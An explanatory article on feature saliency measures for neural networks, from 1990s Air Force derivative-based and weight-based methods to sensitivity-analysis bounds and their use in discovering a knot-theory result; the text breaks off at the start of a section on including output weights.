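# Feature saliency measures in statistics and their use for explaining model decisions

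## What feature saliency measures are and where they came from

A feature saliency measure is a number that expresses how much an input variable, or feature, matters to a trained model. A feature might be a patient's age in a model of disease risk, or the brightness of an object in a model that sorts infrared images. Analysts compute each feature's saliency from the trained model and usually rank the features by it.

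A feature can matter to a model in several senses, and each leads to a different measure. An analyst may want to know how fast the output changes when the feature changes, how large the model's internal coefficients on the feature are, whether the feature scores higher than a column of random numbers, or how much accuracy the model loses without it. More recent methods divide the prediction for a single case among its features. These measures can give different results for the same model.

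Much of the early work came from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school in Ohio. In *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, written there, Steppe (1994) catalogued the measures then available for small neural networks, derived the relations between them and tested them on data.

### The network

The networks in this work have an input layer with one node for each feature, a middle layer of hidden nodes (the older papers say "middle nodes") and an output layer. Every input node connects to every hidden node, and every hidden node to every output node. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A hidden node adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, and puts the sum s through the sigmoid function:

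sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at s = 0, is steepest there, and flattens out towards 0 and 1 at the extremes. Write xᵢ for the value of feature i, wᵢⱼ for the weight from feature i to hidden node j, and vⱼₖ for the weight from hidden node j to output k, with w₀ⱼ and v₀ₖ for the biases. The whole network is then two formulas, one for the hidden nodes and one for the outputs:

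hⱼ = sigmoid(w₀ⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

zₖ = sigmoid(v₀ₖ + Σⱼ vⱼₖ hⱼ)

In a classification problem there is usually one output for each class, and the largest output decides the class.

George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989 that even a network with a single hidden layer and linear output nodes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, given enough hidden nodes. The proofs don't determine how many nodes a particular problem needs, and Steppe chose the number largely through pilot runs.

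The weights start at small random values, commonly between −0.5 and 0.5, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts them. It takes one case at a time, measures the squared difference between the outputs and the right answers, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks this error. Steppe split each data set at random into a training set for adjusting the weights, a "training-test" set for deciding when to stop, and a validation set for estimating accuracy on new cases. If training runs too long, the error on the training set keeps falling while the error on the training-test set begins to rise, a sign that the network is memorising its examples.

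Because training starts from random weights, two networks trained on the same data end up with different weights, even when they classify equally well, and so they give the same feature different scores. Some runs also get stuck in a poor solution. In one experiment, 21 of 51 networks missed the required error rate of 7% on the training set. Steppe discarded such failures and typically averaged the saliencies of 30 successful networks. A score from one network describes that network, so it takes an average over many to learn much about the problem itself.

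Before training, the analyst also normalises the features by putting them on a common scale. Typically, each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, or to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Without this step, saliency would partly reflect the units of measurement. Restating a panel's thickness in inches instead of millimetres, for example, makes the output's rate of change per unit of thickness 25.4 times larger, although neither the panel nor the model's predictions have changed. Normalisation doesn't entirely remove the problem. Under 0-to-1 scaling, one extreme reading stretches the range, so one unit of the scaled feature represents a larger difference than is found among most cases, and the rate of change per unit is larger as a result.

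### A model with two features

A very small model makes the measures easier to compare. It has two features, a and b, both normalised to run from 0 to 1, and a single output:

output = sigmoid(4a + b − 2)

The model has no hidden layer. The weight on *a* is 4, the weight on *b* is 1 and the bias is −2. With both features at 0, the output is 0.12. Changing only *a* to 1 raises it to 0.88, while changing only *b* to 1 raises it to 0.27. With both at 1, it reaches 0.95. Intuitively, *a* matters more than *b*, but how much more depends on how we define importance. We compute every measure below for this model.

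The only calculus these measures need is the partial derivative, which is the rate at which an output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the output is 0.5. Raising a by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.01, so the partial derivative with respect to a is about 1. Raising b by 0.01 instead raises the output by about 0.0025, so the partial derivative with respect to b is about 0.25.

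The sigmoid's slope at any point equals output × (1 − output), so the derivative with respect to a is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. When both features are 1, the sigmoid is nearly flat and the derivative is only 0.18.

In a network with a hidden layer, a feature reaches the output along several paths, one through each hidden node. The derivative adds them up:

∂zₖ/∂xᵢ = zₖ(1 − zₖ) Σⱼ vⱼₖ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) wᵢⱼ

Each path contributes the product of its two weights and the slope of its hidden node. A positive path and a negative one can cancel, so a feature with large weights may still have little effect on the output at a given point. The slopes depend on the values of all the features, so changing one feature can change the derivative for another.

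### Global and local scores

In the small model, the derivative with respect to a was 1 at one point and 0.18 at another. Both are local scores because each describes the model at one case. A global score describes the model over a whole data set, for instance by averaging the size of the derivative over all cases.

The Air Force measures are global, meaning they summarize a feature's effect over all cases. This suits their purpose, because an analyst who removes a feature removes it for every case. But if a feature strongly affects one case in a hundred and has no effect on the rest, its average may be lower than that of a feature with a mild effect everywhere, and the ranking would mislead someone who wanted to understand the exceptional case.

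Modern work on image classifiers often uses the same derivative as in the 1990s, but to explain a single decision rather than the model as a whole. The course notes *Salience Maps* take one image and one class, and compute the derivative of that class's score with respect to each pixel. The resulting map has a value for every pixel and applies only to that image.

### Why the Air Force wanted saliency

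Feature saliency measures were originally meant for deciding which features to drop. Most of the reasons Steppe lists for dropping features concern accuracy or the cost of measuring, storing and processing them. A network tuned to a limited set of examples can pick up accidental patterns in irrelevant features and then do worse on new cases.

More features also require more data. A rule of thumb from D. H. Foley's 1972 work is to have more than three training cases in each class for every feature, so a model with nine features needs at least 28 examples of each class, and one with ninety needs at least 271. Foley derived the rule from problems with two classes and normally distributed features, so it is a rough guide for other problems, but it explains why analysts with a few hundred cases cared about each extra input.

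In principle, researchers could have trained a network on every possible subset of features and kept the best subset. But nine features have 511 non-empty subsets, so training 30 networks for each would have taken more than 15,000 runs for a modest problem. Saliency measures required less computation because one trained network yields a score for every feature.

Explaining single decisions was not among the aims. The closest item on Steppe's list is the hope that fewer features would make a solution "both understandable and practical", which concerns the whole model. Some researchers outside the Air Force came closer to explanation. In 1992 Guo and Uhrig, whose work Steppe reviews, averaged derivatives to find which variables most affected the heat rate of a nuclear power plant. They wanted to show its staff where to look for gains in efficiency, not to reduce the number of inputs.

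### From Ruck to the 1997 survey

The Air Force line of work began with target recognition. In *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*, Ruck (1990) introduced a saliency measure built from the derivatives of the outputs and found that it ranked features much as a conventional statistical technique did. "Multilayer perceptron" is another name for the kind of network described above. Ruck also proved in this dissertation that a network trained for classification approximates the best possible statistical classifier in the least-squared-error sense. This result later allowed researchers to interpret a network's outputs as estimated probabilities.

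A year later Tarr (1991), in *Multi-Layered Feedforward Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*, proposed a measure that used only the weights leaving a feature's input node and needed no derivatives. Tarr's wider subject was "fire and forget" weapons, which choose a target and guide themselves to it. Such a system has to separate an object from its background and then reduce it to a few measurements before it can classify the object. A score that was much easier to compute was appealing because computing power was limited and there were many candidate measurements.

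In *Bayesian selection of important features for feedforward neural networks*, Priddy, Rogers and colleagues (1993) derived saliency from the network's probability of error instead of its raw outputs. Around the same time, Lisa Belue and Kenneth Bauer looked for a way to choose a cutoff between features to keep and features to drop, which a ranking alone does not provide. They added a column of random numbers to the data and kept only the features whose saliency clearly exceeded that of the random column.

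Steppe, whose dissertation Bauer supervised, combined these ideas in 1994 and turned the comparison with noise into a formal statistical test. Researchers then turned to the amount of computation that so many repeated training runs required, and Sumrell (1996), in *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, tried to screen features in a single run.

Steppe and Bauer's 1997 survey, *Feature Saliency Measures*, sorted the field into "two basic philosophies". Derivative-based measures are based on how much a feature changes the network's output or probability of error. Weight-based measures are based on the size of the weights leaving the feature's input node. This division fits the Air Force measures well, but it does not cover every measure available by then. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, who wanted to trim unnecessary parts from networks, had defined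 a unit's relevance as the difference in error with and without it. They used a derivative only as a shortcut for estimating that difference.

### Three test problems

Steppe used three data sets to test whether the measures could separate useful features from useless ones.

The exclusive-or problem uses artificial data. Each point has two coordinates, x and y. Points in one pair of diagonally opposite quadrants belong to class 1, and points in the other pair belong to class 2. No single straight line separates the classes, and neither coordinate helps predict the class without the other. Steppe added five columns of noise to 600 random points, using one as the reference and including the other four with x and y as candidate features. The networks had four hidden nodes. Only x and y matter, and this is the only one of the three problems where the right answer is fully known beforehand.

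The projectile problem uses records of 281 firings of armour-piercing incendiary projectiles at panels. The network predicts whether a projectile functioned completely or in some other way. Its four input variables are the projectile's striking velocity, its striking mass, the thickness of the panel, and the secant of the angle of impact, which is 1 for a head-on hit and grows as the hit becomes more oblique. Steppe added two columns of noise and used five hidden nodes. The training set has only 181 firings and the validation set only 50, so each misclassified validation firing shifts the validation error by two percentage points.

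The infrared problem has the most features. Each of its 550 cases has nine measurements of an object in an infrared image, and networks with four hidden nodes were used to distinguish targets (tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers) from everything else. Steppe compared the measures on the nine features alone, then added two noise features for the screening test.

| Infrared feature | What it measures |
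|---|---|
| Length/width | Ratio of the object's length to its width |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the pixel values on the object |
| Maximum brightness | Brightest value on the object |
| Compactness | Pixels on the object as a share of the rectangle around it |
| Complexity | Border pixels as a share of all the object's pixels |
| Mean contrast | Object's average brightness divided by that of the local background |
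| Contrast ratio | Object's brightest pixel divided by its darkest |
| Bright pixel ratio | Share of the object's pixels within 10% of its maximum brightness |
| Difference of means | Object's average brightness minus that of the local background |

Some of these features overlap by definition. Mean contrast and difference of means both compare an object with its surroundings, one by division and the other by subtraction, so if one is removed from a network's inputs, the network can recover part of its information from the other.

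## Saliency as how much the output changes with a feature

If a model uses a feature, its output should change when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Derivative-based saliency is the average size of this change over many points. Unlike measures based on the weights alone, it accounts for paths through the network that cancel each other out. The backward pass used in backpropagation gives an output's derivatives with respect to all features at once. The result is also easy to interpret because it is a change in output per unit of the feature.

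A derivative belongs to one point, however, so the analyst has to decide where to evaluate it and how to combine the results.

### Choosing the points

Steppe began with the measure an analyst would use if computing cost nothing. At any point x, add up the sizes of the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to feature i:

fᵢ(x) = Σₖ |∂zₖ/∂xᵢ|

Integrated saliency is the average of fᵢ over the whole feature space, a box whose sides are the observed ranges of the features:

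integrated saliency of feature i = (1/volume) ∫ fᵢ(x) dx

The absolute values stop positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. When the features run from 0 to 1, integrated saliency is the total amount the outputs rise and fall as feature i moves from 0 to 1 with the others fixed, averaged over all values of the other features. In the small model, output = sigmoid(4a + b − 2), the output only rises as *a* goes from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.735. The average rise for *b* is 0.184.

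For a real network, the integral is impractical to compute. A grid with R values for each of M features has Rᴹ points, so ten values for each of ten features would require 10 billion evaluations. Steppe compared three feasible approximations, which differ only in the points they use.

Ruck's measure uses what Steppe calls pseudo-data. It takes each training case, replaces one feature's value with R evenly spaced values across that feature's range, and does the same for every other feature in turn. With P training cases, this makes P × M × R points. The random-data measure draws points at random from the box. The known-data measure uses the training cases as they are:

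known-data saliency of feature i = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ |∂zₖ/∂xᵢ|, evaluated at each training case xₚ

| Measure | Points needed | Infrared problem (300 training cases, nine features, R = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Rᴹ | 1 billion |
| Pseudo-data (Ruck) | P × M × R | 27,000 |
| Random data | As many as the analyst draws | No fixed number |
| Known data | P | 300 |

Steppe preferred to evaluate saliency at the known data, partly because this takes less computation and partly because the other measures evaluate the network in places where there may be no cases. In one of Steppe's artificial examples, two classes lie far apart on a single feature. The output has to change from one class's value to the other's somewhere in the empty gap, and the data barely constrain where it changes or how steeply. Integrated saliency includes all of this change. The known-data measure avoids the gap, but the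 output is nearly flat where the cases are, so a feature that separates the classes perfectly can get a small score.

The size of a score therefore means little by itself, and Steppe compared saliency ratios instead. Ratios are steadier, as the small model shows. Its derivatives for *a* and *b* are 1.0 and 0.25 at (0.5, 0), and 0.181 and 0.045 at (1, 1). If the data consisted of only the four corners of the square, the known-data scores would be 0.452 and 0.113, well below the integrated ones. Each of these pairs has a ratio of 4 to 1 because both derivatives contain the same sigmoid slope, which cancels in the ratio.

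With several hidden nodes, the slopes no longer cancel completely and the ratio can change from point to point. In the infrared problem, where the networks had four hidden nodes, this made almost no difference. The saliency ratio between the top and bottom features was 4.54 with pseudo-data, 4.56 with random data and 4.53 with known data, even though one of these measures needed 90 times as many points as the one that needed the fewest.

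Other researchers have since arrived at the known-data measure independently. In 2015, Kärkkäinen presented the mean absolute derivative over the training data as a new technique in *Assessment of Feature Saliency of MLP using Analytic Sensitivity*. To test it, Kärkkäinen trained networks on every possible subset of the features in three small data sets and checked whether the best subsets contained the features with the highest scores.

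On the Seeds data, which have seven features, the best subset was the three features with the highest scores. On Iris, which has four, the two highest-scoring features were also the two most useful. The ranking was less reliable on Glass, which has nine features and very uneven classes, where the subset with the fewest misclassifications included a feature ranked seventh by its derivatives. Kärkkäinen also cites an ecological study that compared seven ways of scoring the inputs of a network that predicted the density of trout nests. Partial derivatives were the most useful of the seven, mainly because they were the most stable and informative, though the study used only one data set.

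### From outputs to errors

In classification, analysts usually care more about mistakes than about outputs, so Priddy and colleagues based their measure on the probability of error. If zₖ estimates the probability that a case belongs to class k, 1 − zₖ estimates the probability that it does not. They took the derivative of this error probability with respect to each feature at Ruck's pseudo-data points and added up the absolute values over all classes.

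Steppe showed that this produces Ruck's measure again, because the derivative of 1 − zₖ is −∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, which has the same magnitude as the derivative of the output. Priddy and colleagues had missed the equality because they wrote the error probability as the sum of the other classes' outputs. They could prove only that their measure was at most K − 1 times Ruck's, where K is the number of classes. The two measures therefore rank features the same way, though the probability of error gave analysts another justification for using Ruck's.

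Steppe and Bauer then looked at the error of the classifier as a whole. The estimated probability that it misclassifies a case is 1 − z_max, where z_max is the largest, or winning, output. Averaging the size of this derivative over the training cases gives

error-based saliency of feature i = (1/P) Σₚ |∂z_max/∂xᵢ|

This needs the derivative of only one output for each case instead of all K, so *Feature Saliency Measures* calls it "more efficient". It also leaves out changes among the other classes that don't affect the network's confidence in the predicted class.

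The new measure is closely related to the known-data one. Known-data saliency adds the derivative of the winning output to those of all the others. Suppose that the outputs always sum to one, as probabilities should. Any rise in the winning output then requires an equal total fall in the rest:

∂z_max/∂xᵢ = −Σ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, summed over the other classes

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The winning output therefore contributes at most half of the total, and error-based saliency is at most half of known-data saliency. With two classes, error-based saliency is exactly half, because there is only one other output. With more classes, it reaches half only if the losing outputs all move in the same direction.

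Steppe checked the result on 30 trained networks for the exclusive-or problem, which has two classes. Both quantities came to 1.001 for x and 1.078 for y, matching the algebra. Steppe also tested networks with two hidden nodes on four classes, each a round cloud of points in two dimensions, and scored the bias by treating it as a feature fixed at 1.

| Feature | Half of known-data saliency | Error-based saliency |
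|---|---|---|
| x | 0.879 | 0.843 |
| y | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| Bias | 0.360 | 0.387 |

In this example, only x stays within the upper bound on error-based saliency. The values for y and the bias exceed it by about 7%, although Steppe concluded that the measure is generally below the bound when there are more than two classes. The likely reason is that the proof assumes the outputs sum to one, whereas each output in these networks has its own sigmoid, so their sum can vary. If the winning output rose while the other three did not change, error-based saliency would equal known-data saliency instead of half of it. Many later networks end in a softmax layer, which makes the outputs sum to one, and for those networks the bound holds exactly. The ranking isn't affected here, since x is ahead of y on both measures.

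### Surplus hidden nodes and long training

Derivatives reflect everything the network has learned, including accidental patterns in the training data. Steppe built three problems to see how much this distorts the scores, each with one useful feature and one noise feature. The two classes were far apart in the first problem, overlapped slightly in the second and heavily in the third. A single hidden node was enough for all three.

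With one hidden node and 80 to 100 passes through the training data, the derivatives clearly distinguished the useful feature from the noise. On average over 30 networks, the useful feature scored about 9 times as high as the noise when the classes were far apart, and 14 to 18 times as high when they overlapped. With further training, this ratio either held steady or rose.

With more than one hidden node, long training lowered the ratio in all three problems. The surplus nodes had nothing useful left to learn, so they began to fit chance patterns in the noise feature, which raised its saliency. With heavy overlap, the ratio had begun to fall by 500 passes. With slight overlap, it did not fall until about 5,000 passes in networks with two hidden nodes. With no overlap, surplus nodes raised the ratio at first, because many output curves separate such classes equally well and the extra nodes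 let the network settle on a different one.

Steppe found that surplus hidden nodes absorbed information from the noise without changing how many cases the network misclassified, so an analyst who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the saliency scores getting worse. Steppe advised using as few hidden nodes as the problem allows. The same drift affects any test that compares features against a noise feature, because the noise feature's saliency grows with training.

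### The same average in statistics

Engineers ask a similar question about computer simulations. A simulation may have dozens of uncertain inputs and take hours to run, so engineers want to know which inputs they can safely fix at a typical value. Researchers in global sensitivity analysis, the field that studies this problem, arrived at the same average separately.

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to screen the inputs of a simulation by changing one at a time. From a random starting point, an engineer moves one input by a fixed step, runs the simulation again and divides the change in output by the size of the step. Morris called the result an elementary effect. The engineer repeats this for every input from R starting points, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects. With d inputs, this takes R(d + 1) runs.

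Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging their absolute values instead. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give the limit of this average as the step becomes very small. For a model G whose inputs run from 0 to 1, it is

∫ |∂G/∂xᵢ| dx

This is Steppe's integrated saliency for a network with one output.

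Ilya Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko worked with the average of the squared derivative, νᵢ, because it can be related to variance. The standard measure in the field is the total Sobol index, which measures how much of the output's variance involves a given input. It equals half the average squared change in the output when input i gets a new random value and the others stay fixed, divided by the output's total variance. The index ranges from 0, when the input has no effect, to 1. It is easy to interpret but usually takes many model runs to estimate.

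Sobol and Kucherenko proved that the squared derivative puts a ceiling on it. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

total Sobol index of input i ≤ νᵢ / (π² × variance of the output)

The proof uses a Poincaré inequality, which limits how far a function can vary from its average if its slope is small. The proof applies it to the part of the output that depends on input i. If that part has a small slope almost everywhere, it can't account for much of the output's variance.

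This gives derivatives a theoretical justification that Steppe's work did not provide. A small enough νᵢ proves that an input is unimportant, but a large νᵢ does not prove that it is important, because the output may change steeply over short distances without varying much overall.

Both situations occur in the small model. If *a* and *b* are independent and uniformly distributed, their total Sobol indices are 0.95 and 0.054. The upper bound for *b* is 0.065, which is close to its actual index and would justify fixing *b* if an error of that size were acceptable. The upper bound for *a* is 1.04, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. The indices, which are shares of variance, differ by about 18 to 1, while the slopes differ by 4 to 1, so an analyst who reports how much more *a* matters has to say on which scale.

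Larger tests show the same pattern. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the ceiling to many other input distributions and tried it on a standard function with 20 inputs, ten of which have almost no effect. Those ten all had ceilings of 0.014 or less, so the method would have correctly screened them out. Some of the inputs that did matter had ceilings that were far too high, including one with a total index of 0.165 and a ceiling of nearly 8. The researchers suspected that this input's long-tailed distribution caused the problem, because rare extreme values produced very large derivatives.

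Lamboni and colleagues also show that average squared derivatives can misrank inputs without normalisation. In their model of how far a river will overflow a dyke, the river's flow has the largest total index of the eight inputs, 0.353, but the second-smallest average squared derivative. Flow varies by thousands of cubic metres per second, so a change of one cubic metre per second has a tiny effect. When they multiplied each average by a constant that reflects the input's spread, flow ranked first.

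Derivatives also need 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than Sobol indices, according to an estimate by Lamboni and colleagues. Kucherenko and Iooss note that if the simulation's code supports the kind of backward pass that neural networks use, the derivatives for all inputs together take at most four to six times as much computation as one run, however many inputs there are.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are independent, which rules out data with overlapping features, such as the infrared set. Kucherenko and Iooss also warn that for highly non-linear models, derivatives and Sobol indices can rank the important inputs very differently. The standard inequality fails for some heavy-tailed distributions, and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) develops weighted versions for these. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives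 an example with two normally distributed inputs in which the upper bound is exact, equalling the total index of one half.

Engineers still use these methods. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applied Morris's procedure to a model of metal strength with only 44 runs. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses derivative-based measures in active learning, where earlier results determine which simulation to run next. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers who replace a slow simulation with a fast trained model first use global sensitivity analysis to find the dominant inputs, then local explanations for particular designs. They also point out that engineering inputs are often highly correlated,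 in which case the guarantee does not hold.

### A theorem about knots

The best-known success of averaged derivatives is in pure mathematics. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) used them to find a connection between two branches of knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that don't change when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. The researchers suspected that they could predict the signature from the geometric invariants, but nobody knew of a formula.

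They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 nodes to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, against 25% for a baseline guess, so some relationship had to exist. To find out which invariants carried it, they calculated

saliency of feature i = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

This is the known-data measure with the loss L, which training minimizes, in place of the network's outputs. The score therefore describes how the network's error changes with a feature. Here, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

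The change gives more weight to cases the network gets wrong. Suppose the small model's output is the probability of class 1. At (1, 1) the output is 0.95. If the case belongs to class 1, the loss changes at a rate of 0.19 per unit of *a*. If it belongs to the other class, the rate is 3.81. The ratio between *a* and *b* is 4 to 1 either way, but in a larger network the extra weight on mistakes could alter the ranking. The analyst also needs to know the right answer for every case, unlike with the output-based measures.

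Three inputs stood out: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, and the longitudinal translation. All three describe the shape of the knot's cusp, a region of the surrounding space close to the knot. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different random weights and different splits of the data to put error bars on the scores. They then trained a new network on the three inputs alone, and it was as accurate as the original. This new network tested the choice of inputs without relying on derivatives.

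The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, which by itself predicts the signature with 78% accuracy in a simple linear model. They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the natural slope by at most a constant multiple of the volume plus another constant, but this is false for some specially constructed knots. The corrected version includes the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the surrounding space gets and had been among the next most salient inputs. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves that the difference is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius.

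Some readers thought the result had been oversold. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, points out that the network and its derivatives served only to pick three relevant inputs from about twelve. People chose the candidate inputs, found the formula, corrected the conjecture and proved it. Davis argues that with so few inputs and millions of examples, conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

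This is a fair account of who did what, but it only concerns whether the problem needed a neural network. It doesn't suggest that the derivatives identified the wrong inputs. Davis also did not run the conventional analysis. The signature depends on a ratio of the cusp measurements, so a linear regression on the raw inputs might have missed part of the relationship.

Other mathematicians have used the same method. Manko (2022), in *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume*, applied the same average to a problem in geometry, predicting a minimum volume from the properties of 4,319 polytopes (many-sided solids). The scores suggested that the coordinates of the corners hardly mattered and that the numbers of corners and boundary points mattered most. When Manko removed the coordinates, the share of new cases that the network predicted to within 5% stayed above 99%, but the share within 1% fell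 from 84% to 79%, so the coordinates had carried a little information. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the knot result as teaching material, taking students from the saliency scores to the final conjecture.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging absolute values gives one number per feature, which does not show the direction of the effect, where it occurs, or whether it depends on other features.

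In the exclusive-or problem, raising x makes class 1 more likely when y is on one side of its midpoint and less likely when y is on the other. The signed derivatives largely cancel, so x would look almost irrelevant without absolute values. With absolute values, x gets a known-data score of about 2.0 and y about 2.2. But two features that each had a steady effect of their own could get the same scores, so an analyst can't tell from the scores that x is useless without y. If the analyst dropped either feature, the network would do no better than chance.

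Reporting the signed average alongside the absolute one recovers some information about direction. If the two have the same size, increasing the feature always moves the output in the same direction. Summing over outputs also hides direction, because the total doesn't show which class's output the feature increases. Guo and Uhrig avoided this in their power-plant study by scoring each output separately.

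It is harder to tell from a saliency score where a feature affects the output. A feature with a slope of 0.2 everywhere has the same average as one with a slope of 2 in a tenth of the cases and zero in the rest. The squared measure gives them different scores, 0.04 and 0.4, but doesn't show where the steep region is. The knot result may be an example of this problem. The injectivity radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so its term in the theorem seldom matters. Its saliency over randomly sampled knots was moderate, yet the first conjecture, which left it out, failed.

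One remedy is to skip the averaging. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) trained separate networks to predict different knot invariants and calculated each network's derivatives at every knot. It then compared the networks knot by knot using the cosine similarity of their derivatives, which is high when two networks respond to the inputs in the same proportions and with the same signs. Networks trained on related invariants had similar derivatives. This comparison requires derivatives for each knot, because two networks can have the same average for every feature and still respond to different knots.

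Morris's standard deviation can signal interactions between features with little computation. If a feature's effect varies a lot from one starting point to another, the effect either depends on the other features or is nonlinear. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes the usual display, a scatterplot of the standard deviation against the absolute average, with one point for each input. The plot can't distinguish interactions from nonlinearity.

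Second derivatives can detect interactions between inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss describe a measure that averages the square of ∂²G/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, the rate at which the effect of one input changes with another. It is zero when two inputs don't interact, and it gives an upper bound on their joint share of the variance, much as νᵢ does for a single input. Every pair needs its own score, so the nine infrared features need 36. The measure also depends on which quantity is treated as the output. In the small model, *a* and *b* are added inside the sigmoid, but the sigmoid flattens as either one grows, so the second derivative of the output is −0.16 at (1, 1). An analyst who measured the sum before it entered the sigmoid would find no interaction.

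## Saliency as the size of a feature's weights

Averaging derivatives requires running the network forward and backward at every chosen point. Tarr's measure needs only the trained weights. It squares each weight leaving a feature's input node and adds up the squares:

weight-based saliency of feature i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²

For an infrared network with nine features and four hidden nodes, this means squaring 36 numbers.

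Tarr reasons from how backpropagation updates weights. Each update to wᵢⱼ is proportional to the feature's value times an error signal at hidden node j. If the feature helps to predict the class, the updates tend to have the same sign and the weight moves steadily away from zero, whereas the updates for an irrelevant feature vary at random and its weight fluctuates around zero. By the end of training, useful features should therefore have large positive or negative weights.

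Tarr set two conditions for using weight size to measure saliency, and Steppe repeats them. The network must have a suitable number of hidden nodes, because extra nodes also enlarge the weights on irrelevant features. The features must also have about the same range, because a feature with one-tenth the range of another needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect.

In the small model, output = sigmoid(4a + b − 2), the absolute weights of *a* and *b* are in a ratio of 4 to 1, as are the derivatives. Squaring the weights, as Tarr does, exaggerates the gap to 16 to 1 but doesn't change the ranking here. Steppe also tried the sum of the absolute weights, the square root of Tarr's sum and the largest absolute weight, and found no appreciable difference among the three. Ecologists use Tarr's score under the name "relevance", which *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing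 Artificial Neural Networks* defines as an input's sum of squared weights divided by the total for all inputs.

### How the weights limit the derivatives

Steppe proved that a feature's weights put a ceiling on its known-data saliency. The proof starts by writing out each derivative as a sum over the paths through the hidden nodes:

known-data saliency of feature i = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ |Σⱼ zₖ(1 − zₖ) vⱼₖ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) wᵢⱼ|

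The first step replaces the absolute value of the sum over paths with the sum of the paths' absolute values. This can only raise the result, because paths with opposite signs no longer cancel. The slopes zₖ(1 − zₖ) and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) are always positive, so only the weights need absolute values:

known-data saliency of feature i ≤ (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ Σⱼ zₖ(1 − zₖ) |vⱼₖ| hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) |wᵢⱼ|

The weight |wᵢⱼ| is the same for every case and every output, so it can come out of those two sums. For each hidden node, this leaves

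cⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ zₖ(1 − zₖ) |vⱼₖ| hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)

Nothing in cⱼ depends on i, so its value is the same for every feature. The result is

known-data saliency of feature i ≤ Σⱼ cⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

The constant cⱼ reflects how strongly hidden node j affects the outputs over the training cases. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so cⱼ is at most a sixteenth of the sum of the node's absolute output weights. A feature with small weights therefore can't have a large derivative-based saliency unless the output weights are large. A feature with large weights can still have a small saliency, because its weights may cancel or may lead to a hidden node that stays on the flat part of its sigmoid or has a tiny output weight.

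With one hidden node, each feature has only one path to each output, so no terms can cancel and the saliency equals c₁|wᵢ₁| exactly. Because c₁ is the same for both features in a comparison, the ratio of their saliencies equals the ratio of their absolute weights. Steppe recommends using weights for these networks because they give the same relative saliencies as derivatives with less work.

With several hidden nodes, a plain sum of weights counts every node equally, however little it affects the output. Suppose a network has one output and two hidden nodes, with output weights of 4 and 0.2. A useful feature has weights of 4 and 1 to the two nodes, and a noise feature has weights of 0.4 and 2. All the weights are positive, so the contributions through the two nodes don't cancel. If the sigmoids' slopes average out the same along both paths, the derivative-based saliencies are in the ratio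 of (4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) to (4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2), or 8.1 to 1. The absolute weights add up to 5 and 2.4, a ratio of only 2.1 to 1, because most of the noise feature's weight leads to a node that has little effect on the output.

Steppe observed the same tendency in trained networks. In the three problems with one useful feature and one noise feature, weights and derivatives gave about the same ratio of useful to noise saliency when the network had one hidden node. With more hidden nodes, the weights always gave a smaller ratio than the derivatives, because the noise feature's weights grew faster than the useful feature's. Surplus nodes may not be the only cause, since pilot runs on the infrared data suggested that the networks needed all four of their hidden nodes, yet the ratio between the top and bottom features was still smaller with weights (3.2 to 3.5) than with derivatives (about 4.5).

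### Including the output weights

An obvious improvement is to account for what happens after the hidden node. Two methods that do this became popular outside the Air Force, especially in ecology and engineering.

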